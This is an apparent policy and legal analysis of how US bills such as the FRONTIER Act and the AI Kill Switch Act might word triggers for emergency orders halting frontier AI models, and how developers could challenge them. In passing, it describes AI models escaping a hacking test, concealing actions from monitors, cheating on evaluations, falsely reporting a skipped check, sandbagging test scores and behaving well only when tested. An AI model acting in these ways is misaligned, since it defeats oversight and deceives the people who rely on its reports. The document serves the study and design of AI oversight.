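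Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of what became the SAFE AI Act (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The later discussion draft would require models to meet government safety standards, and government evaluators inside the companies would test them before internal or external use. Hashim and colleagues write that the Secretary of Commerce could block a release that seemed "unacceptably dangerous".

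With standards in place, that phrase would work rather like "adequate protection". But Hashim and colleagues report that the Secretary would get the emergency power almost immediately, while most other measures would not start for 18 months. An order issued in the meantime could face the missing-baseline problem.

The draft would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, require companies to set and obey "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities". If a company's models improved faster than its limit allowed, an official could act without finding a dangerous model or predicting a particular disaster, but would need an agreed measure of capability.

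Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act takes the licensing approach. His December 3 announcement, carried by Targeted News Service, promised oversight of the most advanced and "most dangerous" AI development. As with a reactor license, ignorance about the model would count against the developer, but a requirement that applied only to release would miss the deceptive model. Hashim and colleagues think the bill would in effect formalize the Trump administration's current approach, which differs sharply from the June executive order's promise of no mandatory licensing.

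The draft that Senate negotiators discussed in September would also have given AI companies a duty of care and overridden state AI laws, according to Stan.

### California and Europe

Much of the FRONTIER Act's vocabulary comes from California's SB 53. Both define catastrophic risk in nearly the same way, with the same casualty and money thresholds and the requirement of a single incident. However, SB 53 refers to "expert-level assistance" with a weapon, while the FRONTIER Act refers to help that is "not publicly available". An official applying California's phrase would compare the model with a human expert, while one applying the federal phrase would compare it with what people can already find.

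The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* groups SB 53 with the New York and Illinois laws as closely related statutes. SB 53 is a disclosure law with no emergency power, so a vague definition would at worst lead a developer to file an unnecessary report or dispute a fine. The FRONTIER Act would use almost the same words to decide whether a company may keep running its model, a decision that may require more precise wording than a disclosure law does.

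CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus that developers should implement and publish safety frameworks. That consensus does not extend to when a government should be able to stop a model. California may revisit which models SB 53 covers, because the law directs the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the relevant definitions every year, starting by January 2027.

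Article 93 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission request that a provider restrict the availability of a general-purpose model, withdraw it or recall it where "necessary and appropriate". A provider that refuses can face a fine. The trigger for a milder measure is more demanding. Before requesting that a provider reduce a model's risks, the Commission needs an evaluation that raises "serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk". The article does not repeat that condition for a withdrawal.

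The Act's definition of systemic risk is also wider than the American list of disasters. It includes effects on fundamental rights and on society as a whole, as well as significant effects on the EU market because of a model's reach. Diffuse harm from duplicate payments has the necessary reach, but the definition also requires the risk to be specific to a model's "high-impact capabilities", and sending a payment twice hardly counts as one.

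### Narrow or broad?

Supporters of a narrow trigger want developers to know what the law covers, and a list of weapons and crimes is easier to plan for than the word "dangerous". Capitol Releases quotes a supporter of the July FRONTIER Act who promised "clear rules of the road". Representative Scott Peters, one of the sponsors, wanted "clear, uniform" standards instead of a "fifty-state patchwork".

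They also want protection from arbitrary orders, and the June controls are their best evidence. At the invented rate of $2 billion in benefits a year, 18 days without a model would cost its users about $99 million. That loss might be worthwhile if the danger was real, but without a stated reason, neither the company nor the public could judge whether it was. Hashim, who criticizes Anthropic's draft, still describes it as the work of a company "targeted by a capricious executive branch". The writer Zvi Mowshowitz was more critical, writing that Anthropic worried more about enforcement against itself than about whether the government could enforce rules against everyone.

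Supporters of a broad trigger think waiting is the greater danger. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), Senator Schiff cites rogue agents that researchers have lost control of, warns that "we can't wait", and compares the present with Congress's failure to regulate social media. Nat Purser of AVERI, quoted by Hashim, wants any federal system that replaces state laws to be able to "evolve in time". On this view, a fixed list of disasters will always leave out some danger its drafters did not foresee. An official who had seen the records of OpenAI's agents in May would have had to predict mass casualties or a billion-dollar loss to use the FRONTIER Act's emergency power, even though the company's controls were plainly failing.

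The two sides could agree on more than the words "narrow" and "broad" suggest, because a trigger can be narrow in one part and broad in another. The July FRONTIER Act is broad about timing and probability but narrow about the kind of harm. Under Anthropic's draft, an order would be hard to get mainly because of the procedure required. A drafter could partly meet the demand for predictability by listing the harms precisely, and partly meet the demand for early action by not requiring the harms to be imminent.

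Others oppose giving officials such a power at all. According to CSIS, the federal government worried that overregulation would have "chilling effects" on AI development and actively opposed state attempts to regulate frontier models. Opponents can reasonably argue that even a carefully worded power would discourage investment, since a company could lose its main product on an official's prediction. They can also argue from the events of June that if officials were willing to use export controls without explaining themselves, they might use a new power the same way, perhaps to pressure a company they disliked.

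The June controls did not depend on an AI statute, so rejecting every new trigger would still leave officials with export law and its undefined term "unacceptable risk". A new statute might protect developers better, but only if it also restricted the use of older powers.

The July FRONTIER Act would require the Secretary to state the criteria for lifting an order and forbid a second provisional order against much the same activity unless the facts were materially different. The Act would also be the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Any other action taken substantially on that ground would be unenforceable.

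That protection depends on the official's reason. An official who cited a different national security concern could argue that the rule did not apply. If the official gave no reason, as in June, the developer would have to prove what it was.

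## What would each possible rewording catch, and what would it miss?

The proposals before Congress differ mainly in what an official would have to prove. A drafter can choose among at least six kinds of wording. The example clause for each is invented and does not appear in any bill.

In all six clauses, "grave harm" means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in losses, from a single incident. The figures come from the July text of the FRONTIER Act. Using the same definition throughout makes it easier to see the effect of the rest of the wording, but the single-incident limit will usually exclude the diffuse harm. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out that an earlier federal draft, the Great American AI Act, did not require a single incident. With a definition like that, the diffuse harm could qualify under any wording that depends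 on a risk of harm.

### "Imminent", applied to the risk

> *Illustration:* The agency may restrict a model that presents an imminent risk of grave harm, meaning a material risk that exists now, even if the harm may come later.

This clause changes only how soon the harm must be expected. The capable model qualifies if the official can show that the risk is material. The deceptive model probably does not, because nobody can say what grave harm its concealment threatens.

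A drafter could instead tie "imminent" to the length of a proceeding, as in the deadline test. The capable model might not qualify then, because the chance of grave misuse during the proceeding may be small.

Under the specimen clause, an official who considered even a small risk to be material could restrict a model that twenty vetted scientists use under close supervision at a vaccine laboratory. But without the FRONTIER Act's word "impending", the clause would miss a model that will probably gain a dangerous capability later in its training.

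The SAFE AI Act may use this kind of wording. Representative Sara Jacobs described its emergency power as a way to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger", according to her office. A bill with those words would need to define "immediate".

### "May present"

> *Illustration:* The agency may restrict a model that it reasonably believes may present a risk of grave harm.

This softer wording requires a lower probability and less proof, and it drops the imminence requirement. The capable model easily qualifies. The deceptive model probably does too if it has access to important systems, because its record of hiding things gives reasonable grounds for suspicion.

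The clause would catch almost every frontier model, including harmless ones. If the developer of a harmless translation model wrote that it had not yet ruled out dangerous uses, that sentence might be enough for an order, and other developers would learn to write less candid reports. The clause would still miss a dangerous model that nobody has reason to suspect, such as one that recognizes tests and behaves well during them.

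Older statutes limit such a low standard in ways that this clause does not. Hazardous waste law also requires the danger to be imminent, and chemical law allows regulators only to order tests.

### A listed capability

> *Illustration:* The agency may restrict a model that reaches the published threshold in an official evaluation of a capability on the agency's list.

Under this wording, the agency considers the kind, size and probability of harm when it decides what to list. The official then has to prove only the model's test score. Timing no longer matters, and the model alone counts as the dangerous thing.

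The capable model qualifies if the list includes the ability to help with biological weapons. The deceptive model does not qualify, because the list covers what a model can do, not what it tends to do. The diffuse harm does not qualify either, because no agency would list the ability to enter a wrong figure on a form.

The clause would wrongly catch a powerful hacking model that a software company keeps on isolated computers to find flaws in its own products. If the list covered only weapons and hacking, the clause would miss a model that could run an enormous fraud without help.

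A list is clear, and a developer can test its own model against it before release. But a list goes out of date quickly. A threshold based on the AI Security Institute's simulated company network would have clearly separated the two Astra models from the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Once every leading model can pass, though, the test no longer helps an official decide which one to restrict. Raising the threshold would restore the distinction, but it would also allow abilities that the agency considered dangerous a year earlier. That makes sense only if the danger has fallen, for example because software companies have fixed the flaws that such models exploit.

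Developers could also game the score. Suppose a test has 200 questions and the threshold is 120 correct answers. A model that averages 62 percent correct would miss the threshold by chance about one time in four. If a developer ran three independent tests and reported only the lowest score, the reported score would miss the threshold almost 60 percent of the time. The developer could also train the model to do badly on that type of question while leaving most of the ability intact. The agency should therefore run the tests itself, count every run and keep the questions secret, even though it publishes the capability being tested and the threshold.

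The FRONTIER Act contains a milder version, in which a score would inform the decision but not settle it. Under the July text from the U.S. House of Representatives, if the Secretary of Commerce has published methods relevant to a finding, the Secretary must apply them in a technical assessment before making that finding.

### A capability without safeguards

> *Illustration:* The agency may restrict a model that has a listed capability unless its developer shows that its safeguards stop the attacker described in the agency's standard.

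This wording treats the model and its safeguards together as the dangerous thing and shifts part of the burden of proof to the developer. It fits the capable model closely because the developer can end the order by repairing the safeguards.

The deceptive model and the diffuse harm would normally fall outside it. But an agency could count monitoring of internal use as a safeguard. If a standard had required OpenAI to run its reasoning monitors on its hacking tests, an official could have acted in May without predicting the July break-in.

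This wording also stays useful longer than a bare list. When every leading model can break into the test network, an official can still distinguish the well-guarded ones from the others. The description of the attacker would need regular revision, though, because ways around safeguards spread quickly.

The clause would wrongly catch a small company's well-guarded model if the company had not finished the tests needed to show that the safeguards work. It would miss a model whose safeguards stop the novice described in the standard but not a trained biologist.

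A drafter could list particular safeguards, such as a misuse filter, instead of describing an attacker. An inspector could check such a list quickly. But a developer that protected its model in a better way, perhaps by keeping it on an isolated machine, would fail the test because it had no misuse filter, even though it didn't need one.

### Conduct

> *Illustration:* The agency may restrict a model that has evaded its developer's control or hidden its actions from its supervisors, outside a test designed to provoke that behavior.

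A conduct test replaces the prediction of harm with a past event that the official can prove from records. It covers the deceptive model but misses the capable model, which has done nothing yet, and the diffuse harm, which comes from mistakes the model makes without deception.

The closest example of a trigger based on capability is the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026). Its sponsors' announcement emphasizes what a system can do, but the bill's text lets the Secretary of Homeland Security issue an order only after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred. Such incidents include a system sabotaging a shutdown instruction, concealing itself from a monitoring mechanism, or pursuing a goal that neither its developer nor its operator intended. The Secretary therefore could not issue an order about a capable model that had not been involved in a covered incident.

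It is unclear whether the bill would cover the diffuse harm. The bill also counts unintended conduct that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage, and the $1.2 billion in losses is twelve times that financial threshold. But the developer would argue that millions of unrelated mistakes are not one "occurrence", the word the bill uses to define an incident.

The bill's exclusion for tests causes another problem. It covers anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's models broke out during a test of their hacking ability. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* reports that lawmakers cite the episode as evidence that voluntary commitments are not enough, but the bill's text is dated July 13, eight days before OpenAI disclosed the break-in, which may explain why the exclusion fits so badly. An official could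 argue that the test ended when the models left what Washington Examiner's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled after hack by rogue model* calls a "controlled environment", because the bill defines red-teaming as testing inside one. The developer would answer that "other structured testing" has no such limit. The specimen clause mostly avoids this argument by excluding only tests designed to provoke the behavior in question, much as the FRONTIER Act does for deception.

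Drafters also disagree about which conduct should count when no one is injured. According to the California State Assembly, SB 53 treats loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, but does not require an injury when a model deceives its developer to subvert monitoring.

A conduct test could easily catch too much. It could cover a coding assistant that reports a spelling check it never ran, because the assistant has hidden something from its supervisor. Misconduct may also be common, since all five models in the AI Security Institute's study tried to cheat. The test would also miss a model that obeys a poisoner's request for help.

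The more serious drawback is that a developer may be better off not looking for incidents. Suppose a model hides its actions in 12 of 50,000 tasks. A developer that carefully reviews every task finds all 12 and risks an order, while one that reviews a random 1 percent has an 89 percent chance of finding none. A duty to report incidents does not solve this, because the 15-day deadline in the AI Kill Switch Act starts only when the developer becomes aware of one. The bill lets the Secretary reduce a fine if a developer volunteers that it broke the law, but it does not promise a milder order to a developer that promptly reports an incident.

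A drafter could require a minimum amount of monitoring and limit the first order against a developer that reports its own findings. Neither measure would stop a developer from training a model on the concealments it finds, which might only teach the model to hide better.

### Compliance

> *Illustration:* The agency may restrict a model if its developer has not completed a required test, filed a required report or obtained a required approval.

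Under this clause, the official has to prove only that the developer failed to do something, which is easy. The official doesn't have to show the kind, size, probability or closeness of harm. For example, Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's SI Force, an AI task force, gave frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors. On January 1 an official could check who had signed a contract, but would learn little about whose model was dangerous.

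Whether the clause covers each of the three test cases depends on the duties behind it. If the capable model's developer ran the required tests and honestly reported the alarming results, it has complied, and the agency could stop the model only under an approval requirement like the one in the MONITOR Act. The clause covers the deceptive model if the duties extend to internal use and the developer failed to report the concealment. It covers the diffuse harm only if the duties include testing for ordinary errors.

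A trigger based on missed filing requirements would wrongly catch a safe model whose developer filed a report two days late, and it would miss a dangerous model whose developer filed every form on time.

Lawmakers usually penalize late paperwork with fines, because halting a useful model over it would be disproportionate. Under SB 53, large developers can owe up to $1 million per violation, according to Wilson Sonsini's *California Enacts Major AI Safety Legislation for Frontier AI Developers* (2025). A company with $5 billion in yearly revenue takes in that much in less than two hours. A drafter could reserve halts for missing safety tests or approvals and penalize late reports with fines that grow each day.

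Whether an approval requirement works also depends on whether the agency has enough staff. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that requiring assessment before release is effective only if the agency can keep pace with every frontier release. Suppose five companies each release eight models a year and a thorough assessment takes one team three weeks. Two teams could finish about 34 of the 40 assessments. The other six models would have to wait, or the teams would have to rush.

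### Combining the wordings

Joining two tests with "or" covers more models than joining them with "and". A clause triggered by either serious concealment or a listed capability without safeguards would cover both the deceptive model and the capable one. Requiring both concealment and access to important systems would exclude the coding assistant that skipped its spelling check. Neither combination would cover the diffuse harm.

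A statute can also require less proof for a short order than for a longer one. Under the July text of the FRONTIER Act, a 45-day provisional order needs only a preliminary determination, while a 90-day final order needs a full written finding. The Secretary can renew a final order for up to 90 days at a time, but only with a new finding based on the facts at that point. Every order and renewal requires an imminent catastrophic risk, so the bill raises only the standard of proof for longer orders.

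A drafter could use the "may present" wording for a 45-day order and allow renewal only if there is a material risk of grave harm or a capability without adequate safeguards.

A low bar for intervening will catch some harmless models, so the first order should cost little to obey. Suppose one of 20 models is dangerous, and officials suspect it and eight harmless ones. If each model is worth $2 billion a year to its users, halting all nine for 45 days would cost users of the harmless models almost $2 billion. Blocking only the riskiest kinds of request for the same period would cost them about $99 million, if it removed 5 percent of the benefits.

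When the order on the deceptive model comes up for renewal after 45 days, the official may know no more about the model's aims than at the start. The order would then lapse, and the model would regain its access. To avoid this, the first order could require the developer to preserve its records and run specified tests. A refusal would justify renewal under a compliance test, so the developer could not end the order by stalling. If the developer cooperated and the results were still unclear, the official might keep only the limits on the model's access.

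The AI Kill Switch Act adjusts the remedy instead of the length of the order, by requiring that any order be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident. It also directs the Secretary to consider requiring companies to be able to slow a model, disable one of its abilities or restore an earlier version when there is a "credible risk" of an incident. But the Secretary could not order any of those steps until an incident had happened. Allowing these milder steps when there is a credible risk, while reserving a shutdown for actual incidents, would close that gap.

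### Who should update the list?

If Congress wrote the list of capabilities into the statute, it would have to amend the statute whenever models changed. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) makes a similar criticism of California's law, which relies on an agency's annual report to keep up with the technology. The group wants federal agencies to be able to set standards.

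Developers know their models best, and the FRONTIER Act would require large developers to publish the thresholds they use to identify dangerous capabilities. Those thresholds would be useful evidence but a poor legal trigger, because the company with the most lenient threshold would be the least likely to reach it.

An agency is the better choice for setting the threshold if it can both raise and lower it. The July text of the FRONTIER Act applies to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. The Under Secretary must consider improvements in efficiency when reviewing that figure, but can only raise it. Suppose the computing needed to reach a given ability halves each year. After three years, a model trained with 1.25 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations could do what a model at the threshold does today, and the Under Secretary could not bring it under the Act. The AI Kill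 Switch Act would require yearly updates to the companies and technologies it covers, but not to its list of incidents.

One workable approach would be for Congress to define the harms and the agency to list the dangerous capabilities. The FRONTIER Act already provides for expert panels on particular catastrophic risks to advise on licensing verifiers, and similar panels could advise on the list. If a dangerous capability is discovered suddenly, the agency might list it for six months and keep it there longer only after taking public comment. The agency should also remove capabilities that are no longer dangerous, or the list would eventually cover every model on the market.

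With grave harm limited to a single incident, the six specimen clauses give these results:

| Wording | Parts of the trigger it changes | Capable model | Deceptive model | Diffuse harm | Harmless model it would catch | Dangerous model it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Imminent", applied to the risk | Closeness in time | Yes; doubtful if tied to a proceeding | Probably not | No | A closely supervised vaccine research model | One about to gain a dangerous capability in training |
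| "May present" | Probability, closeness, proof | Yes | Probably, if it has important access | No | A translation model with a candid safety report | One that behaves well only in tests |
| Listed capability | All six; the agency judges the harm in advance | Yes, if listed | No | No | A hacking model on isolated computers | One with a dangerous ability not on the list |
| Capability without safeguards | As above, but safeguards count and the developer shares the burden of proof | Yes, until repaired | Not usually | No | A well-guarded model with unfinished tests | One whose safeguards stop only novices |
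| Conduct | All six; a past event replaces predicted harm | No | Yes | No | A coding assistant that hid a skipped spelling check | An obedient model that helps a poisoner |
| Compliance | All six; a missed duty replaces danger | Only if approval is required and refused | Only if the developer broke a duty | Only if the duties cover ordinary errors | A safe model with a late report | One with perfect paperwork |

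## On what grounds could a developer challenge each wording?

A developer that receives an emergency order can challenge the order itself or the statute behind it. If a court decides there was too little evidence for the order, the official may be able to gather more and issue a new one, but if the court strikes down the statute, the government loses the power against every developer. A loose wording such as "may present" gives an official wide discretion in judging the facts but raises doubts about how much power Congress has delegated. A precise list of capabilities raises fewer of those doubts but doesn't cover a danger that nobody listed.

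No court appears to have ruled on a trigger written for AI models, so both sides would have to argue from cases in other fields.

### Whether the statute covers AI

The simplest argument is that Congress gave the official this power for a different purpose. Until 2024, judges generally accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, and judges now decide for themselves what a statute means.

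A statute's wording can still give an agency some discretion. The Court recognized that Congress sometimes lets an agency define a term, or uses a flexible one such as "appropriate" or "reasonable". A judge then mainly checks that the agency stayed within the limits Congress set and reasoned properly. "Unreasonable risk" and perhaps "adequate protection" give an agency this kind of discretion. The hazardous materials definition of "imminent hazard" gives it less, because a judge can apply most of that definition directly.

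The developer would also rely on the major questions doctrine, under which an agency needs clear authorization from Congress to claim a power of great economic or political importance. The Supreme Court used similar reasoning when it blocked OSHA's vaccine-or-test rule. The doctrine could well apply to an order to switch off a product with hundreds of millions of users, particularly if the official relied on a statute about cargo.

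A court can strike down an official's action even when the official has declared an emergency. In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court considered tariffs that President Trump had imposed after declaring emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits. He relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), a 1977 law that allows a President to "regulate" importation. The Court held, six to three, that IEEPA does not authorize tariffs. The law's list of powers never mentions them, and no earlier President had read it to include that power.

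Only three of the six justices in the majority relied on the major questions doctrine, which they wrote has no exception for emergency statutes. The other three reached the same result by ordinary interpretation. The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2026) concludes that the doctrine now appears "more tenuous". It may be more useful to AI developers than that suggests. All three dissenters had joined the Court's 2022 decision applying the doctrine to power plants, and one of them, Justice Brett Kavanaugh, has argued mainly against using it in foreign affairs. Six justices might still be willing to apply it to an order against an American model used in the United States.

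The tariff case was about what a President may do in an emergency. The Court did not decide whether trade deficits were an "unusual and extraordinary threat", IEEPA's trigger. A President who uses IEEPA must also declare an emergency under the National Emergencies Act. That act does not define "national emergency", require specific findings or provide for judicial review, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *One Year of Trump's Energy Emergency in Context and in Court* (2026).

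A developer challenging an IEEPA order would therefore do better to attack its scope than the declaration of emergency. The law's wording would support such an order better than it supported tariffs, since it lets a President "prohibit" the "use" of property. But a foreign country or national must have an interest in that property, and the threat must come mainly from abroad. A model that an American company runs for American users might not qualify.

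The Court has sometimes read a trigger itself strictly. In *Trump v. Illinois* (2025), the statute allowed the President to call up the National Guard when "unable with the regular forces" to execute the laws. The Court thought that "regular forces" probably meant the military, and it left in place an order blocking the deployment. The ruling was preliminary, but it shows that even a President's emergency finding can fail because of how a court reads the statute's wording.

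A developer could also cite the executive order of June 2, which, according to Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026), disclaims any intention to authorize "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The developer would present this as evidence that the executive branch did not think it had such a power. The government would answer that the disclaimer limits only what the order itself authorizes.

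A developer could use these arguments to seriously challenge any of the four old phrases in its present statute. The arguments are much weaker against a statute that names frontier models and says that an official may halt them. Judges would still have to decide borderline disputes, such as whether a rival chatbot makes dangerous help "publicly available", and they would do so without deferring to the agency. If Congress wanted the agency to settle such points, it could expressly let the agency define the terms by regulation.

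### Whether Congress handed over too much

Under the nondelegation doctrine, Congress may leave the details of a law to an agency only if it gives the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. A developer would argue that wording such as "may present a risk" or "unacceptably dangerous" leaves the official to make the law.

The Supreme Court has struck down statutes under the nondelegation doctrine in only one year, 1935, and it declined to revive the doctrine in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). That case concerned a fund that subsidizes phone and internet service. Telephone companies pay into the fund, and the Federal Communications Commission decides how much they owe. The challengers objected that Congress had set no maximum. The Court held, six to three, that it was enough for Congress to require "sufficient" funding for services that met listed criteria. It read "sufficient" as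 setting a maximum as well as a minimum, because the Commission could not collect more than the program needed.

"Adequate" could work the same way in an AI statute only if Congress also said what the safeguards must be adequate to prevent.

*Touby v. United States* (1991) is even closer. The Attorney General could temporarily ban a new drug when necessary to avoid "an imminent hazard to the public safety". Two people convicted of making a drug banned in this way argued that Congress had delegated too much power. The Court unanimously disagreed, noting that the Attorney General had to consider the pattern and scale of the drug's abuse and the risk to public health. A drafter worried about this challenge could add a similar list of factors for AI.

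The delegation argument is strongest against "may present", which covers almost every frontier model and so lets the official choose among them. It also has some force against a list of capabilities if Congress lets the agency add whatever it considers dangerous. Defining grave harm in the statute, as all six specimen clauses do, largely answers the objection. But three justices dissented in *Consumers' Research*, and an emergency power over a major industry would give them a good opportunity to press their view again.

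### Vagueness and fair notice

A law can also be unconstitutional if people can't tell what it forbids, or if it is so open-ended that officials can enforce it however they like. The Federal Communications Commission lost on the first ground in *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2012). It had begun treating even a single swearword on television as a violation, and it applied this new policy to programs that stations had broadcast before the change.

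Courts usually tolerate vague rules more when they apply to businesses, which can take legal advice or ask the regulator, and less when a law carries criminal penalties or restricts speech. Under the U.S. House text of the FRONTIER Act, violating an order could cost up to $10 million a day, and a willful violation could bring up to 10 years in prison.

But those penalties apply only to someone who disobeys an order. By then the developer has received the order, which describes "with reasonable particularity" what creates the risk, which uses are restricted and what corrective action, if any, would be enough. That makes it hard for the developer to argue that it lacked notice.

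The bans in California's SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act were more open to challenge, because a developer would have had to judge the risk for itself before any official issued an order.

The developer's best precedent on risk is *Johnson v. United States* (2015). The Supreme Court struck down part of a sentencing law that covered crimes with a "serious potential risk of physical injury", mainly because judges had to imagine the ordinary version of a crime and estimate its risk instead of examining what the defendant had done. The Court added that it generally saw no problem with applying a phrase such as "substantial risk" to real conduct.

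On this ground, a developer would find it harder to challenge an official who tests a particular model with particular safeguards than one who asks what a system "can" do for an imagined user without describing that user's skill or resources. The standard attacker in the "capability without safeguards" clause would help by supplying that description. The conduct test has a different weakness, because "hidden its actions" might describe anything from sabotage to an incomplete log.

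### Inadequate reasons or evidence

An official with a valid statute can still lose in court by explaining a decision badly. The leading case is *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983). NHTSA had required carmakers to install airbags or automatic seat belts, but dropped the requirement because it thought people would detach the belts. The Supreme Court held that the agency had acted arbitrarily because it had not considered requiring airbags alone.

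Under "unreasonable risk", the developer could also cite the asbestos decision, in which the court faulted EPA for failing to study milder measures. An official who halted the capable model without considering better safeguards would make much the same mistake.

In *Ohio v. EPA* (2024), the Supreme Court suspended an air pollution plan because EPA had not properly explained whether the plan still made sense if some of the states dropped out. A developer could similarly ask at a hearing what halting its model would achieve if three rivals offer models that are just as dangerous. The official may have a good answer, such as that the other three will be halted next, but would have to state it.

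Courts may also examine whether an agency's stated reason is its real one. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court sent back a decision to add a citizenship question to the census because the explanation seemed "contrived". A company that believed officials were punishing it for its politics would cite that case, although courts rarely order agencies to reveal their private deliberations.

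In the government's favor, judges defer to an agency's scientific predictions, as the nuclear waste case shows. The Supreme Court did so again in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), a case about the environmental review of a Utah railway. *Loper Bright* does not remove this deference, because it applies to facts and predictions. A judge might independently decide what "material risk" means and then accept the agency's estimate of the risk.

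A challenge to the evidence is strongest against "imminent hazard", because an official must show that harm is likely soon, and against "unreasonable risk", because that wording may require a comparison. Even if a clause requires only a "material" risk, the Benzene decision would make an order against the deceptive model harder to defend.

Clauses based on a test score or a missed duty are much easier to defend on the facts. But a developer that could not dispute its model's score might instead challenge the earlier rule that listed the capability or set the threshold. That challenge would at least take place on a full record, after public comment and with less urgency.

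### Orders without a prior hearing

When the Supreme Court approved emergency mine closures in *Hodel*, it relied on both the criteria for issuing an order and the procedure that followed. A mine operator could request temporary relief, and the Secretary of the Interior had to answer within five days.

The Court has accepted longer waits. In *Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation v. Mallen* (1988), regulators had suspended a bank president indicted for a felony. The statute allowed 30 days to hold a hearing and another 60 to decide. The Court unanimously upheld the statute, partly because a grand jury had already found probable cause for the charges, so the suspension was unlikely to be baseless.

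In *Barry v. Barchi* (1979), New York had suspended a harness racing trainer for 15 days after his horse tested positive for a drug. The Court thought the test was a good enough reason to suspend him before a hearing, but it ruled for the trainer because state law did not guarantee a prompt hearing afterwards.

A capability evaluation is reasonably comparable to a drug test, because someone other than the official produces the result and the developer can later argue that the test was faulty. An order based only on an official's suspicion would lack that support. The "may present" clause is therefore more vulnerable to challenge than a listed capability when an official acts without notice, though a short and limited order would reduce the risk. *Hodel* also helps the government, because the Court spoke favorably of older triggers that were nearly as loose.

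The compliance clause has the opposite problem, because a violation is easy to prove but may have nothing to do with an emergency. If the developer of a safe model files a report two days late, the government would struggle to justify halting the model before hearing from the company. "Unsafe condition" alone has a similar defect, which may be one reason the railway and pipeline laws require something more.

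### Free speech

A developer might argue that a model's weights are speech. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a case about a law professor who wanted to publish encryption programs, the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects computer source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. Weights are harder to defend on that basis, because nobody writes them line by line and a person who reads them learns almost nothing. Even with ordinary code, courts have allowed the government to regulate what a program does, as the Second Circuit did in 2001 with software that unlocked copy-protected DVDs.

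The argument about outputs is stronger, because people use models to get information and the First Amendment protects the right to receive it. The law is unsettled, though. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida declined at an early stage to hold that a chatbot's output is speech, but she let the company assert its users' right to receive information.

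If outputs are speech, a halt might be a prior restraint, an order that stops expression before it occurs. Courts are extremely suspicious of such orders. In 1971, the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. The government's best precedent on weapons is *United States v. The Progressive* (1979), in which a federal judge in Wisconsin temporarily barred a magazine from publishing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works. It is a limited precedent because the government dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar information.

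The government would prefer to compare a halt order with the law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose access to the American market. The Supreme Court upheld that law unanimously in *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), even though about 170 million Americans used the app. The Court assumed that the law affected speech but accepted that Congress was mainly concerned about China's access to users' data, a concern unrelated to what anyone said on TikTok. An order against a model that broke into servers would have a similar justification.

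The capable model is a harder case because the danger lies in the information it gives people. An order that blocked only certain virology answers would be easier to defend as reasonable, but it would single out particular information, so a court might examine it more strictly than an order that paused the whole model. The official could reply that the law already limits the expert help that people can give to dangerous people. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Court upheld a ban on giving designated terrorist groups training and advice, even for peaceful purposes. That law applied only to people who knew whom they were helping, whereas a model usually operates without information about who its users are.

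In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court reviewed a state law that barred cinemas from showing films without a state board's approval. The Court required a prompt decision by a judge and placed the burden of proof on the censor. If courts treated a model's release as speech, a licensing law like the MONITOR Act would need similar protections.

### How the FRONTIER Act would change the odds

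The July text of the FRONTIER Act would determine when and to whom a developer could make these arguments. Suppose the Secretary of Commerce issued a provisional order and the developer applied for a hearing on the last possible day.

| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The order takes effect when the developer receives it |
| 10 | The deadline to apply for a hearing |
| 40 | The Secretary's deadline to hold the hearing and decide |
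| 45 | The order lapses unless the Secretary has replaced it with a final one |
| 135 | A final order issued on day 45 lapses unless the Secretary renews it |

At the hearing, the Secretary must hand over all the information behind the order and show that "adequate evidence" supports it. The sponsors' summary, Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), calls this the "burden of justifying the order". It is not a heavy burden. The bill does not define "adequate evidence", but the NRC uses the term for a standard below "more likely than not". In a 1972 case about suspending a government contractor, the D.C. Circuit compared it to the probable cause that police need for an arrest. The Secretary may also have chosen the hearing officer.

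During those 45 days, no court could review whether the evidence was good enough or whether the facts fit the definition of catastrophic risk. A developer could sue only by claiming that the emergency section itself, or the Secretary's structure or authority under the Act, violated the Constitution. It could therefore immediately raise nondelegation, vagueness or the lack of a prior hearing. It is less clear whether it could bring a constitutional claim against a particular order, for example that officials had issued it to punish the company for criticizing them. Courts are reluctant to read a statute as barring every constitutional claim, so a judge might agree to hear that one.

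A court could examine a provisional order only after the Secretary had issued a final one. If the Secretary let the provisional order lapse, no court would ever decide whether the finding was correct. A provisional order that lapsed after 18 days, as long as the June export controls lasted, would therefore escape review. The Secretary could not issue a second provisional order without materially different facts, which limits abuse but does not correct a mistaken finding.

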